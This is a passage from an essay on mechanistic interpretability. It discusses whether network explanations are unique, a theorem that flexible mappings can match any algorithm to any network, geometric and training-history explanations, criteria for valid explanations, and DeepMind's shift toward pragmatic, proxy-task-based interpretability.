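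Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works, even if it isn't unique. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough for someone who wants a single answer, because that criterion didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. A stricter standard could require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. But uniqueness may be too much to ask. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that make identical predictions but describe the world in different terms.

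A second result concerns the test that researchers use to match algorithms to networks. They run both on one input, replace an intermediate value with the value it would have on another input, and check whether the outputs still agree. To do this in the network, they need a mapping that shows which part of the activations corresponds to that value. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

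| Assumption | How reasonable it is |
|---|---|
| One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended | True of text and digital images |
| No layer loses any information about the input | Almost certainly true of transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding |
| At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
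| The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network performs the task correctly | Usually true of networks that people want to explain |

If the activations identify the input, they contain enough information to work out every intermediate value in any algorithm. If every output can also be produced by some set of activations, then changing the activations can always make the network give the algorithm's answer. An unrestricted mapping can therefore connect the activations to the algorithm like a lookup table.

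In experiments, flexible mappings matched an algorithm to a network even when the network couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence about two people, such as Juana and Kristi. If the sentence ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues compared this algorithm with language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their nonlinear mappings matched it perfectly to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The match came from the mapping itself, as it can with an overly powerful probe.

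The theorem proves that a mapping exists, but a researcher still has to find one from limited data. Sutter and colleagues' mapping did badly on names that it hadn't seen in training, and for one algorithm in another task, even the nonlinear mapping did little better than guessing. Restricting the mapping to rotations also helps, because in the 410-million-parameter model, rotations matched the algorithm well only once the model had learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring rotations, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

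Saha and colleagues used only linear mappings and checked that shuffled labels gave scores near zero, so the theorem doesn't undermine the subspaces they found in recurrent networks. It does show why such checks are necessary. A good match is evidence for an explanation only if the same procedure would have rejected most wrong explanations.

### Explanations without separate parts

Neuroscientists disagree about whether to explain thought through circuits. The approach named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains an ability by tracing signals through particular neurons and connections. The approach named after John Hopfield, who showed how neurons can compute collectively, treats the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point moving through a space. In this second approach, the wiring matters mainly because it helps explain the shape of the space and how the point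 moves through it.

In one experiment, monkeys had to remember a sequence of two images. When the monkeys answered correctly, the activity of neurons in their prefrontal cortex varied along more independent dimensions than when they made mistakes. The number of dimensions is a property of the population, so describing the neurons one at a time would miss it.

The Othello network shows why extra dimensions can help. A linear probe couldn't separate black discs from white ones using only s (whose disc it is) and t (whose turn it is). If the neurons also represented s × t along a third direction, the probe could separate them.

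Geometric descriptions explain some artificial networks well. A transformer trained to add modulo 113 represents the numbers as points on circles, and describing those circles is much clearer than listing what each neuron does. A geometric description may also still hold after retraining, since the same shape can appear on different neurons.

A geometric explanation can also be modular, because a module can be a subspace of a population's activity. But a geometric pattern isn't necessarily an explanation. The six patterns of activity in the microprocessor were accurate but revealed little about how it works. The circles explained modular addition because researchers also showed how the network uses them.

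We can also explain a mechanism by how training produced it. In the tiny language model described earlier, the large virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" has no clear purpose. It makes sense only as a side effect of superposition that there was little pressure during training to correct.

Explaining a network's behavior by its training history can suggest where to expect similar quirks, but it can't replace looking inside the network. A mechanism that arose for one reason may later serve a different purpose. Training history alone also doesn't show, step by step, how the network turns a particular input into an output.

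### What makes an explanation valid

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

1. It explains the network itself, rather than a larger system that might add search tools or combine several models.
2. It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not only to convenient simplifications.
3. It traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
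4. Evidence could prove it wrong.

None of these conditions involves modules. An explanation of the addition network in terms of circles can meet all four once we know how the network combines the circles. A correlation between a neuron and a property fails the third condition, and so does a history of the network's training.

According to the paper, a network that generalises contains a single true explanation, namely the computations it performs on its representations. This partly answers the problem of the 45,543 descriptions, because an explanation has to match the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs. For example, calling the neuron with activation a + b an OR gate is less faithful than calling it a sum, because it hides the difference between activations of 1 and 2.

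But there may still be no single best explanation. The paper argues that the right level of precision depends on people's goals, and that they also have to choose how to measure precision. An explanation that reproduced every detail would include a lot of noise. Researchers also can't avoid making assumptions by letting an algorithm find the parts. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are linear and that few are active at once, and someone who searches for modules makes the same kind of assumption.

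A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), considers how to choose between competing explanations. It examines four methods, including clustering and sparse autoencoders, and argues that current methods often neglect virtues such as simplicity and unification. Unification means explaining several things by the same principle. By that standard, it would be better to describe the two separate adders that one network learned as two copies of a single mechanism, even though they share few weights.

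The first paper also concedes that the field depends on a conjecture it calls the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. The conjecture is that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. If it is false, better methods for finding parts won't be enough.

### Matching the explanation to the purpose

Someone who wants to detect a property needs a measurement that stays accurate on the inputs the network will receive. A direction in activation space may be enough, even if the network has no modules or another direction would work equally well. If the property belongs to the input, such as the language of a text, the network doesn't even have to use that property.

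Detecting what a network is about to do is harder. If the property we read from its activations has no effect on the output, that property could stay the same while the behaviour changes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a suitable standard, under which activations represent a property only if a probe can read it from them, removing it makes the network perform worse, and inserting it into the activations for another input makes the network treat that input as if it had the property. None of these tests requires a full account of the circuit.

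Modular explanations are most useful for editing, because a good edit changes one behaviour and leaves the others alone. Any division of the network that allows such an edit will do, so the explanation doesn't have to be unique. But it does have to include every part that produces the behaviour. Someone who wanted to remove addition from the network with two adders would have to find both.

Editing doesn't always require an explanation, either. With enough examples, ordinary fine-tuning changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the manual edit did. Understanding the parts is more valuable when examples are scarce, or when someone needs to know in advance what else an edit might affect.

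A guarantee about unseen inputs requires much more, and it depends on which explanation is correct. Both |a − b| and a + b − 2ab compute XOR when a and b are 0 or 1. But if both inputs are 2, the first gives 0 and the second gives −4. Testing a network on zeros and ones can't show which formula it uses, so we would have to examine its intermediate steps.

A guarantee also has to cover whatever the explanation leaves out. Small effects that usually cancel out could add up on an unusual input, as they can when an adversary chooses which subcomponents to leave in. Even if a modular explanation is accurate on average, it can support a guarantee only if it bounds how much the parts can affect each other in the worst case.

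Even a complete explanation of a network would not be enough to guarantee how a system built around it behaves. Many AI systems call tools, run a model repeatedly or let several models interact, and their behaviour can depend on how these parts work together.

### Judging by practical results

Some researchers have decided to focus less on explanation and more on results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025, describes how the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now relies on *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety problem. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only if those fail. It still accepts research driven by curiosity,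 as long as researchers set a time limit and check their findings on a proxy task.

Nanda, who leads the team, presents the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a way to work on critical safety problems using today's models. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that the hope of fully understanding models hasn't worked out. He doesn't expect researchers to understand enough of a model's complexity to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

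One objection is that researchers rarely know in advance how an important discovery will be used. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before they had developed their theories, how those theories would change the world. This is a fair argument against dropping basic research altogether, although the post leaves room for it. It is also easier to remember the curious researchers who succeeded than those who didn't.

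Yogesh's blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving results on a chosen metric. One worry is that a tool that describes a model's thoughts in words can invent thoughts the model never had. The tool might still score well on a proxy task if its inventions were usually close to the truth, much as a probe can score well by relying on clues in the text.

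Proxy tasks are a good way to judge detection and editing methods, because researchers can measure false alarms, missed cases and side effects, and compare the results with simpler methods. They would also show when a modular explanation adds nothing useful, as the fine-tuning comparison partly did. But because a proxy task can only include situations that someone has thought to test, it is a poor way to judge a guarantee.
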